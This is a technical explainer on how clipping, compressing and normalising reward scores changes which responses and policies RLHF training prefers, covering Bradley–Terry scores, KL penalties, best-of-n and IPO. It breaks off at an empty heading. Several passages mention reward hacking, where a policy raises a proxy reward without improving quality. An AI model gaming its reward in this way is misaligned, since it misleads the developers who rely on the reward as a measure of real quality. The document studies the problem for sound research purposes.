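# Compressing and clipping reward scores, and how this changes what is preferred

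## Reward scores, reward models and the ways of limiting them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving its behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and shifting the program towards whatever scored higher. Engineers often limit rewards before the program learns from them, either by squeezing large values closer together (compressing) or by cutting them off at a ceiling (clipping). A ceiling can change which behaviour scores highest.

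*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect of capping rewards at 1 with a simplified game of bowling, in which an episode is a single throw and the reward is the number of pins that fall. With the cap, knocking down one pin earns as much as knocking down ten, so any way of throwing that always hits at least one pin is optimal. For example (with invented numbers), a powerful throw might knock down all ten pins four times in five and otherwise land in the gutter, while a cautious throw always knocks down three. The powerful throw has the higher average reward without the cap (8 against 3) but the lower average with it (0.8 against 1).

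The same cap would do no harm in a game whose only rewards were 0 and 1. Whether a limit on scores distorts them depends on the scale on which differences in score matter. In bowling that scale is known, because every pin counts the same, but for a program that writes answers to questions, someone has to estimate or assume it.

### Where the scores come from

A policy is the rule a program uses to choose actions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. This reward is already as coarse as a clipped one, because a room three degrees off and a room thirty degrees off both earn 0.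 Moves, responses and whole policies can all be ranked by the reward they earn, and "option" here means any of them.

Language models have no scoreboard. Their developers instead train a reward model, a second network that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. The usual raw material is comparisons: an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores by assuming that

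P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here r is the score, σ is the sigmoid function, and β is the steepness, meaning how sharply the probability responds to a difference in score. Standard training fixes the unit of score by setting β to 1. A gap of 1 then means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. So the scores measure how reliably people would choose one response over another, which may differ from how much better it is. These percentages also depend on an assumption about noise in people's choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the sigmoid is one of several curves that could link score gaps to probabilities, and that each leads to a different training objective.

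Fitting a reward model means minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions are bad. For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). A pair scored in the right order with a gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13, a tie has a loss of 0.69, and a pair scored in the wrong order with a gap of 2 has a loss of 2.13. The loss keeps falling as a correct gap widens but never reaches zero, so if annotators always prefer one response of a pair, the loss alone sets no upper limit on the gap. Lambert reports that developers usually make only one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting. Even so, the data constrain very high scores less than the rest of the scale.

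The data do not fix a zero point either. The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, so, as *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) stresses, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the fit equally good. Two responses with scores of 0 and 2 and two with scores of 5 and 7 describe the same preference, 88% to 12%. But after any non-linear transformation, the gap between two scores depends on where the zero point was set. A sigmoid, for example, puts the first pair 0.38 apart and the second 0.006 apart.

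### What training does with a score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Only the order of the scores matters here, so *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that knowing the reward up to any monotonic transformation should be enough to identify the good response.

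That argument holds within one prompt. Rejection sampling, a related method, fine-tunes the model on selected responses. Lambert describes selecting either the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. In his example of five prompts with four responses each, the second method keeps two responses to the third prompt (scoring 0.9 and 0.7) and none to the fifth, whose best score is 0.6. If those scores came from a Bradley–Terry fit, the comparison between prompts would depend on offsets that the loss doesn't constrain.

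The other common use is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Training raises the average reward while charging the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage:

maximise (average of r) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from the new policy π. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely write. The weight λ sets the price. This objective has a known ideal solution, which Halpern and colleagues give in equivalent notation:

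π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x,y)/λ).

Under it, the odds of response A against response B are their odds under the reference model multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/λ). With λ = 1, a score gap of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4; with λ = 0.5, by 55. A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels out, but a change in spacing does not. A transformation that leaves best-of-n untouched can thus still produce a different policy. (Lambert adds that the penalty remains standard when training on human preferences, whereas many developers who train models to reason on checkable problems now switch it off.)

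### Compression, clipping and normalisation

Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit by the limit: clip(r, a, b) = min(max(r, a), b). All scores beyond the limit become equal.

Compression is a strictly increasing transformation that shrinks some differences more than others. It keeps the order and changes the spacing. Pohlen and colleagues used a square-root version,

h(r) = sign(r)(√(|r| + 1) − 1) + εr, with ε = 0.01,

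and applied it to the agent's estimates of total future reward, leaving the single rewards alone. By 2021, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it had become the dominant way of handling unclipped rewards in Atari games. With learned reward models the common compressions are the sigmoid and its logarithm.

Normalisation shifts and rescales scores by constants, most often as (r − μ)/s, where μ is a mean and s is a standard deviation. Scores normalised with the same constants keep their relative spacing. The table shows six raw scores after each transformation. The last column uses their mean (9.17) and standard deviation (18.4).

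| Raw score | Clip to [−1, 1] | Square root | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −1.03 | 0.047 | −3.049 | −0.66 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.731 | −0.313 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.881 | −0.127 | −0.39 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.993 | −0.007 | −0.23 |
| 50 | 1 | 6.64 | 1.000 | −2 × 10^(−22) | 2.22 |

The clip makes four of the six scores equal. The square root keeps 50 well above the rest but narrows the gap. The step from 5 to 50 was nine times the step from 0 to 5 and is now about three and a half times as large. Under the sigmoid, going from 1 to 2 adds 0.150, while going from 5 to 50 adds 0.007. The sigmoid saturates at high scores, meaning that the transformed score hardly moves however much the raw score does. A marginal gain, or small improvement in raw score, therefore raises the transformed score considerably near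 zero but hardly at all at high scores. The log-sigmoid also saturates at high scores, but below zero it soon becomes almost a straight line, so it still separates bad responses from very bad ones. Mathematically, the sigmoid never produces a tie, but in double-precision arithmetic σ(50) and σ(60) both round to exactly 1, so they tie, as they would under a clip.

The position of the limit matters as much as its shape. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including a clip at one standard deviation either side of the running mean. Applied to these six scores, using their own mean and standard deviation, that clip would lower the 50 to 27.6 and leave the other five unchanged. For the sigmoid, Fu and colleagues first subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This cancels the unknown offset, so σ(r −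 r_ref) is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the new response to the reference. A score difference of zero now means "as good as the reference". Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of σ(r − r_ref). Measuring from a reference is better than using an arbitrary zero, but somebody still has to choose the reference, and that choice determines where the responses fall on the curve.

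Normalisation is nearly harmless for a single prompt, because dividing all scores by s has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying λ by s. It causes problems when the constants differ between groups. GRPO, a popular training algorithm for language models, samples several attempts at one task and normalises their scores within that group. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) applies the same formula to robot control, in one benchmark with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With these rewards, a success has a normalised score of 2.65 if it is the only one in eight attempts, but 1 if four of the eight succeed.

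Shifting rewards can also cause problems in tasks with many steps. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) notes that where episodes truly end, adding a constant to the reward changes the optimal policy. For example, an agent that loses 1 point per step in a maze learns to leave quickly. If every step's reward is raised by 2 points, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never leaving.

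### Techniques with similar names

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, clips a ratio of probabilities rather than the reward. It divides an action's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated the data, and limits the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and training has raised the probability of a well-rewarded action from 0.10 to 0.13. The ratio is 1.3, which is above the limit of 1.2, so this batch gives no further incentive to raise the probability. The reward is unchanged, and the next batch can raise the probability again. Fu and colleagues use both PPO's clip and a transformed reward in the same training run.

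Gradient clipping acts later still, on the gradient, which is the list of adjustments to the network's parameters computed from a batch of data. It doesn't change any option's score. If the gradient's length is 40 and the limit is 1, the usual method divides every adjustment by 40, which shortens the step but keeps its direction.

Potential-based reward shaping adds a term to the reward without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. When the discounted terms are summed over an episode, everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state (given Φ = 0 at the end). Actions don't affect that value, so the best policy stays the same. Fu and colleagues also call their sigmoid "reward shaping", but this cancellation argument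 does not apply to it.

### Reasons for limiting scores

Developers limit rewards mostly for practical reasons. Very large rewards make updates erratic. In PPO, a second network, the critic, learns to predict future reward, and Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards increase the variance of what it has to predict, which then destabilises the policy. A developer with many tasks also wants a single learning rate, the multiplier that sets the size of each update. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports that, for 95% of 57 Atari games, typical gradient lengths ranged over more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and almost four with rewards clipped to [−1, 1]. The paper's adaptive normalisation method, Pop-Art, reduced this to less than two, so clipping is not the only way to get a workable learning rate. Developers may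 also distrust extreme scores. Training maximises a proxy reward, a stand-in for true quality, and a policy can raise the proxy without improving quality, which is called reward hacking. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell a very good response from a marginally better one, and if they are right, large gaps at the top of the scale are mostly noise. This last reason concerns the accuracy of the scores, whereas the first two concern how the optimiser behaves and would justify a limit even in a task where every extra point is worth as much as the one before.

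## When compression or clipping changes which option ranks first

Compression never changes which of two responses scores higher, but it can change which of two policies does. A policy's score is an average over all the responses it might write, and compressing those scores before averaging them can reverse which policy has the higher average.

### Single options keep their order

Suppose option A scores a, option B scores b, and f is a strictly increasing function. If a > b, then f(a) > f(b) by definition. Conversely, if f(a) > f(b), then a > b, since a ≤ b would give f(a) ≤ f(b). A therefore outranks B after the transformation exactly when it did before. This is true of every pair of options, so f preserves the whole ranking.

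Best-of-n sampling with one reward model depends on nothing but this order. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average quality of the selected response as

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

Here u is a response's rank by score among everything the language model might write for the prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at that rank, and n·u^(n−1) is the probability density of the rank of the highest-scoring of n samples. The formula depends on the scores only through their ranks, so applying a square root or a sigmoid to the scores does not change V(n).

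This also means that compression cannot curb reward hacking in best-of-n. With n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, so errors there matter a great deal. Gui and colleagues had four reward models score answers to 500 maths problems. When one of them saw the answers without the questions, the share of correct selections peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. No strictly increasing transformation of the scores would have altered that curve. (Such declines were rare in the public sets of responses they also tested, and all of them occurred in code generation.)

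Clipping is different because it creates ties. If k of the n samples exceed the cap, a random tie-break picks the one with the highest raw score only one time in k. Suppose one response in ten exceeds the cap. With n = 64, about six samples do, so best-of-64 is nearly a random draw from the top tenth. The average rank of the selected response falls from 0.985 to 0.95, and drawing more samples cannot raise it. This lowers quality if the reward model ranks the top tenth correctly, but the random draw may do better than the strict maximum if the very highest scores go to bad responses.

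Rounding can also create ties, but only between scores that were already close, whereas clipping ties every score above the limit. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) used sets of 960 scored responses per prompt, with the scores stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. On average, between 6% and 40% of the values in a set were distinct, depending on the models and prompts. The ties had little effect for n of 80 or more, where the average rank of the selected response was at most about 0.001 below its value without ties.

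Compressing first and rounding afterwards is riskier, because in bfloat16 the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 for all raw scores above roughly 6.2, a much lower threshold than in double precision.

### Gambles can change places

The table compares a sure score of 3 with an even chance of 0 or 10, giving the average of each after four treatments of the score. The last column shows the sure raw score that would be worth as much as the gamble.

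| Treatment | Sure 3 | Even chance of 0 or 10 | Sure score equal to the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cap at 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Square root | 1.73 | 1.58 | 2.5 |
| Square | 9 | 50 | 7.1 |

The gamble ranks first on the raw scale and second after the cap or the square root, even though none of the four treatments changes the order of the individual scores 0, 3 and 10.

The square root is concave, which means it rises less and less steeply. The step from 3 to 10 therefore counts for less, relative to the step from 0 to 3, than it did in the original scores. For any concave function, the average of the transformed scores is never more than the transformed average (Jensen's inequality), so spread lowers an option's value. Economists call this risk aversion. A program that maximises the average square root of its score is risk-averse, even if its designer only wanted to keep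 the numbers small. Squaring is convex, so it makes spread raise an option's value instead.

A sigmoid is concave above zero and convex below it, so it favours sure options among positive scores and gambles among negative ones. For example, a sure −3 has a higher raw average than an even chance of −10 or 0, which averages −5. After a sigmoid, the sure option scores 0.05 and the gamble averages 0.25, so the gamble ranks first. The switch happens at zero, which is an arbitrary point for a learned reward.

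Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on what the points are worth. If the points are pounds and the program will play thousands of rounds, the options should be ranked by their raw averages, and both the cap and the square root give the wrong order. If points above 4 are useless to everyone, the capped scale is correct and the raw average overvalues the gamble.

### Only straight lines keep every ranking

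A result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 settles which transformations are safe for gambles. They considered preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities, and assumed four things:

- Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Preferences do not run in circles.
- If one outcome lies between two others, some mixture of the two is exactly as good as it.
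- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.

Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function. That function is unique except for its unit and its zero point. So only positive affine transformations, f(r) = ar + b with a > 0, preserve the ranking of all lotteries.

The last step is easy to prove. Take a lowest score L, a highest score H and any score m between them. A lottery that pays H with probability p = (m − L)/(H − L), and L otherwise, has a raw average of exactly m, so it ties with a sure m. If f preserves all rankings, including ties, then

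f(m) = p·f(H) + (1 − p)·f(L) = f(L) + (m − L) · (f(H) − f(L))/(H − L).

The right-hand side is the height at m of the straight line from L to H. This holds for every m, so f is a straight line.

The proof also shows which comparisons a given curve reverses. Suppose the choice is between a sure score of 3 and a gamble that gives either 10 or 0. The two options are equally good when the chance of 10 is 0.30 on the raw scale, 0.55 after a square root, and 0.75 after a cap at 4. The square root therefore reverses the ranking when the chance of 10 is between 0.30 and 0.55, and the cap reverses it between 0.30 and 0.75. Outside those ranges the ranking stays the same, so a gamble with a 0.8 chance of 10 still ranks above the sure 3, and one with a 0.2 chance still ranks below it.

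If a reward takes only two values, such as 0 and 1, no strictly increasing transformation can change how lotteries are ranked. A straight line passes through any two points, so the transformation is affine on the scores that occur. Normalising all scores with the same mean and standard deviation is also affine, so it preserves the rankings too.

### A policy is a lottery over responses

A language model gives each possible response to a prompt a probability, so it is a lottery in the theorem's sense. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, treat it this way and apply the same four conditions to preferences between whole models. Suppose three responses to a prompt score 10, 3 and 0. One policy always writes the middle response. Another writes the best response half the time and the worst the other half. The second policy has the higher average raw score (5 against 3) but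 the lower average after taking square roots (about 1.58 against 1.73), even though the three responses rank the same on both scales.

The prompt is also a matter of chance, because nobody knows which one a user will send. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B improves the style of the answers to two others. B gives the better answer on two of the three prompts, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response won each comparison can always find the best available model. This result applies the affine theorem to data, because wins fix the order of responses to each prompt, but many different gaps between their scores fit the same order.

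The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores reflects how reliably people choose one response over the other, and Whitfill and Slocum show that this can differ greatly from how much the choice matters. Almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with it, and almost everyone will prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two score gaps would be about equal. Real datasets also usually contain only one judgement per pair of responses, which is too few to measure how often people prefer one to the other.

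The direct way to find the spacing between responses would be to ask annotators to choose between, for example, getting the middle response for certain and having an equal chance of getting the best or the worst. Ordinary preference data don't include such choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) acknowledge a similar mismatch in *The Sign Estimator*, whose theory uses a result about lotteries but defines utility over certain outcomes.

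Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model fitted to these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model fitted to plain choices. That suggests the amounts carry information that choices lack, though a model trained on money values has an advantage in predicting them. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, this is one of the few attempts to measure the scale that compressing or clipping scores might distort.

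### Four ways of combining scores

Chance is one of four places where programs combine scores, and the same problem can arise in each:

- **Chance:** a program averages over uncertain outcomes, such as the responses a policy might write or the dice rolls in a backgammon search.
- **Time:** an agent adds up rewards over the steps of a task.
- **Criteria:** a developer adds separate scores, say for helpfulness and harmlessness.
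- **People:** a reward model averages over raters who disagree.

The ranking depends on whether the rewards are transformed before or after they are combined. The square root of the gamble's average is 2.24, which still ranks above the sure option's 1.73. Averaging the square roots instead puts the gamble second. A developer who wants smaller numbers can therefore safely transform a finished total, as long as the results are not later added or averaged.

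*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test of whether a learned reward is good enough for a given purpose. Many reward functions may fit the same data, and the data suffice if all of those functions lead to the same result. By this test, noise-free comparisons between responses suffice for best-of-n but not for choosing between policies.

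### What the KL penalty does with the spacing

Training with a KL penalty makes the effect exact. For one prompt, with transformed scores, the policy π should maximise

Σ π(y)·f(r(y)) − λ · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The ideal policy has the same form as before, with f(r(y)) in place of r(y):

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(f(r(y))/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of all the numerators, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives a short proof for a general reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives f(r(y)) = λ·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ·log Z. Put this in place of f(r(y)) in the objective, and the terms with π_ref cancel:

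objective = λ·log Z − λ·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is π = π*.

Suppose two responses have raw scores of 2 and 5, and the reference model writes the worse one with probability 0.7 and the better one with probability 0.3. With λ = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the better response by e³, or about 20, which makes it 8.6 times as likely as the worse one. A sigmoid compresses the scores to 0.881 and 0.993, which differ by only 0.113. Training on these multiplies the odds by just 1.12, so the better response is still only about half as likely as the worse one.

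| Policy | Odds, better to worse | Average raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.43 | 2.90 |
| Raw scores, λ = 1 | 8.6 | 4.69 |
| Sigmoid, λ = 1 | 0.48 | 2.97 |
| Sigmoid, λ = 0.0375 | 8.6 | 4.69 |
| Clip at 2, any λ above 0 | 0.43 | 2.90 |

In the fourth row, a smaller λ can completely undo the compression. The sigmoid shrank the gap from 3 to 0.113, and dividing λ by the same factor (about 27) restores the original policy. This works because there are only two scores, and so only one gap. With more scores, the sigmoid generally shrinks the gaps by different factors, while changing λ stretches them all by the same factor. For example, if a third response scores 0, raw scores with λ = 1 multiply the odds of the response scoring 2 over the third response by 7.4. The sigmoid with λ = 0.0375 multiplies those odds by about 26,000, so the policy practically never writes the third response.

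The same difficulty arises across prompts. Matching the result of raw scores with λ = 1 requires a λ of 0.19 after the sigmoid for a prompt whose responses score 0 and 2, but 0.002 for a prompt whose responses score 5 and 8. Training normally uses one λ for all prompts, so whatever value the developer picks, the policy will change too much on some prompts or too little on others.

Changing λ cannot restore the preferences that clipping removes. Two responses above the cap have a reward gap of zero, which stays zero when divided by any λ, so their relative odds are the same as under the reference model. As λ shrinks, the policy approaches the reference model restricted to responses above the cap. Clipped best-of-n approaches the same distribution as n grows, because it also treats all responses above the cap as tied.

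### When is compression harmless?

Compressing reward scores can affect how a model behaves after training, even though it never contradicts a human judgement about which response is better. Wang and colleagues start from the premise that any increasing transformation still steers the model towards preferred responses, so developers are free to look for a better one than the raw score. That search would be pointless if all such transformations had the same effect.

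The objection holds fully for best-of-n within one prompt, provided rounding creates no ties. It also holds at λ = 0, where Aouad and colleagues note that two rewards that rank responses in the same order lead to the same policy, which always produces the top-scoring response. For small positive λ, it holds approximately. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves, for a family of transformations of rank-based rewards, that the ideal policies under any two of them converge as λ goes to zero. But a small λ weakens the main restraint that keeps the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

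Increasing transformations also can't reverse some comparisons between lotteries. If, for every possible score, one policy is at least as likely as another to exceed it, no increasing transformation can make that policy rank lower. This condition is called stochastic dominance. The sure 3 and the gamble fail it, because the gamble is more likely to exceed 5 but less likely to exceed 1. A KL-trained policy and its reference model meet it, since training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises with its score. This explains the theorem in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) that a reward that ranks responses correctly always yields an ideal policy with a higher average true reward than the reference model, as long as responses differ in true reward and the reference model gives each some probability. The improvement can be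 small. In the example above, training on sigmoid scores raises the average raw score by 0.07, compared with 1.79 for training on raw scores.

Aouad and colleagues identify another case in which the order is preserved. If the reference model already gives better responses higher probabilities, the trained policy will too, under any increasing transformation. The policies can still be very different. If the reference probabilities in the example are swapped, so that the better response starts at 0.7, training with the sigmoid makes it 2.6 times as likely as the worse one, while training with raw scores makes it 47 times as likely.

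Another response is to use a training method that ignores the spacing between scores. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) train a model to imitate best-of-n. Their objective depends on a response's score only through the probability that a random response from the reference model scores lower. As long as no responses tie, compressing the scores beforehand changes nothing. *InfAlign* (2024) proves the same for a reward calibrated by rank.

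Spacing still matters in such methods, but it now comes from the reference model. Amini and colleagues show that their objective is never lower than

(n − 1) · (average of log F) − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

which is ordinary KL-penalised training with log F as the reward and λ = 1/(n − 1). Moving from the median response to the 90th percentile adds 0.59 to this reward, and moving from the 90th to the 99th adds 0.10. Those numbers would be the same whether the 99th-percentile response was a breakthrough or barely better than its neighbours.

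In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, the method produced half of the points with the best trade-offs between success and KL divergence, more than any other fine-tuning method. The reward was a classifier's probability that the review was positive, which is already compressed to between 0 and 1, so the result does not show that ranks beat an uncompressed score.

Even the raw score isn't neutral, because the form of the penalty also affects how much a gap counts. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the usual KL penalty with the version that swaps its arguments, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Swapping them has the same effect on the ideal policy as keeping the usual penalty and applying a strictly increasing, convex transformation to the reward. For the two responses above, with raw scores and λ = 1, the swap lowers the odds of the better response from 8.6 to 3.8.

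## How small gains come to be overvalued

A policy often has to trade one improvement against another, because a network of limited size, held near a reference model by a KL penalty, cannot improve every response at once. The trade depends on how much each improvement adds to the transformed score. For a small improvement, this is roughly the gain in raw points times the slope of the transformation at the response's raw score, so the same raw gain counts for more where the slope is steeper.

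The sigmoid's slope at a score r is σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is 0.25 at 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.0066 at 5. A tiny gain at 0 therefore counts about 38 times as much as an equal gain at 5. Raising a response's score from 0 to 1 adds 0.231 to its sigmoid, while raising it from 2 to 5, a gain three times as large, adds only 0.113.

Suppose users send two prompts equally often, and the current responses score 0 and 2. Policy A raises the first score to 1 and policy B raises the second to 5, each leaving the other score unchanged. B has the higher average raw score (2.5 against 1.5), but A has the higher average sigmoid (0.806 against 0.747), so training on the sigmoid pushes the model toward A, even though its raw gain is smaller.

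Whether that is a mistake depends on true quality. Let q(r) be the average true quality of responses that score r. A transformation f weighs all gains correctly if its slope is proportional to the slope of q, and it overvalues gains wherever f′(r)/q′(r) is higher than elsewhere. If every raw point brings the same benefit, the sigmoid overvalues A's gain by a factor of about six per point. But suppose 0 is the score of a reference response, the Bradley–Terry model holds, and the developer cares only about how many users prefer the new response to the reference. Then A wins over 23% of users on its prompt and B wins over 11% on its own, so the sigmoid is right and the raw score overvalues B's gain. (Clipping is the extreme case, with a slope of 1 inside the limits and 0 beyond them, which is how an Atari agent can come to value frequent small rewards above rare large ones.)

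### Raw scores stretch the top of the scale

Uncompressed Bradley–Terry scores give more weight to small gains in preference probability when a response is already strongly preferred, even though leaving scores uncompressed may look neutral. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) examined the theory behind these scores in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If people prefer one response to another with probability p, the gap between their raw scores is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of this function is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.20 to the gap, and moving it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. Going from 990 to 999 supporters in a thousand therefore counts for slightly more than going from 500 to 900. Azar and colleagues say only that this "may be undesirable", which seems about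 right, since the mathematics doesn't rule it out.

To compare the alternatives, they define a general objective called ΨPO:

maximise (average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy being trained, y′ comes from a fixed source of comparison responses called μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, averaging over y′ gives each response y its raw score minus a constant. The objective is then the ordinary one with a KL penalty. Its optimal policy is the same as that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. The ordinary method and DPO therefore both use the log-odds scale, even if their users did not deliberately choose it.

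The table shows how much three gains in preference probability, measured against one fixed reference response, are worth on different scales.

| Scale | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.99 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (raw score) | 2.40 | 2.20 | 2.31 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 2.30 | 0.59 | 0.009 |
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.009 |

The middle row is the log-sigmoid that Wang and colleagues recommend, which emphasizes poor responses. They use the gain in the last column to criticize raw scores in the same way. With λ = 1, the raw score boosts the probability of a response at 0.999 ten times as much as that of a response at 0.99, while the log-sigmoid boosts it only 1.01 times as much.

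### The identity map

Azar and colleagues also object that log-odds are infinite when p = 1, so the ideal policy never writes the losing response, however large λ is. Small samples often give p = 1. Even if only 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a dataset with one judgement per pair contains only zeros and ones. Azar and colleagues suggest that standard reinforcement learning is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection.

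Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p. The reward for a response is then its average chance of beating a response from μ, which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two responses, people always prefer the first, and both μ and the reference model give each a probability of 0.5. The first response beats μ with probability 0.75 (it ties with itself half the time) and the second with probability 0.25, so the ideal policy produces the first with probability σ(0.5/λ). This is 0.62 for λ = 1 and 0.993 for λ = 0.1, whereas DPO gives a probability of 1 for every λ.

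IPO needs no reward model either. For each comparison, it minimises

(log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2λ))²,

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Training raises the winner's odds until they exceed the reference model's odds by a factor of e^(1/(2λ)), and pushing them further increases the loss. The DPO loss keeps falling as the odds grow.

The "identity" function in IPO leaves the preference probability unchanged, so IPO compresses the raw score. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, its reward is the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over comparison responses. Fu and colleagues use the same formula, with ten reference responses per prompt by default. IPO therefore has the sigmoid's problem as well as its advantages. On its scale, the gain from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth 44 times the gain from 0.99 to 0.999, so using IPO means accepting that ratio.

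The ratio also depends on the comparison responses. Raising a response's raw score from 2 to 3 adds 0.07 to its reward if the comparison responses score 0, but 0.23 if they score 2. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses this dependence by writing IPO's ideal policy as a function of the preferences, the sampling strategy and the reference policy. In an online version of IPO, the comparison responses come from the policy itself as it trains, so the steep part of the sigmoid moves to higher raw scores as the policy improves. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), this version is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method for finding a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

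### Tests of IPO

Azar and colleagues ran very small experiments. In one, three actions stood in for responses, and the dataset held three comparisons in which *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. After 18,000 training steps, DPO chose action *a* almost every time for all values of λ, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as λ grew. This confirms that the KL penalty works in IPO when preferences are certain. It doesn't show that probability is a better measure of quality than log-odds, and they left tests on language models to future work.

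*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), one of the first replies, came within two months and pointed out that the IPO loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. If training cuts both probabilities from 0.2 to 0.02, the ratio and the loss stay the same, although the policy has moved far from the reference model.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still favour the worse response. IPO aims for a fixed margin over the reference model, so this happens when the reference model favours the worse response by more than that margin. With λ = 1, the margin multiplies the odds of the better response by 1.65, so a reference model that writes the worse response twice as often as the better one would end up writing it 1.2 times as often. With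 λ = 0.1, the factor is 148, and the problem mostly disappears. Keeping the policy close to the reference model is arguably what a strong KL penalty should do, but it means that a low loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

A test with known rewards modestly supports IPO. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), three responses had true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy had only one adjustable parameter, so it could not represent every set of preferences. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, DPO reached an average true reward of 0.895 and IPO 0.969. Both did worse than choosing at random, which would have given 1, because the data were uneven and the policy was restricted.

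### The comparison with Elo ratings

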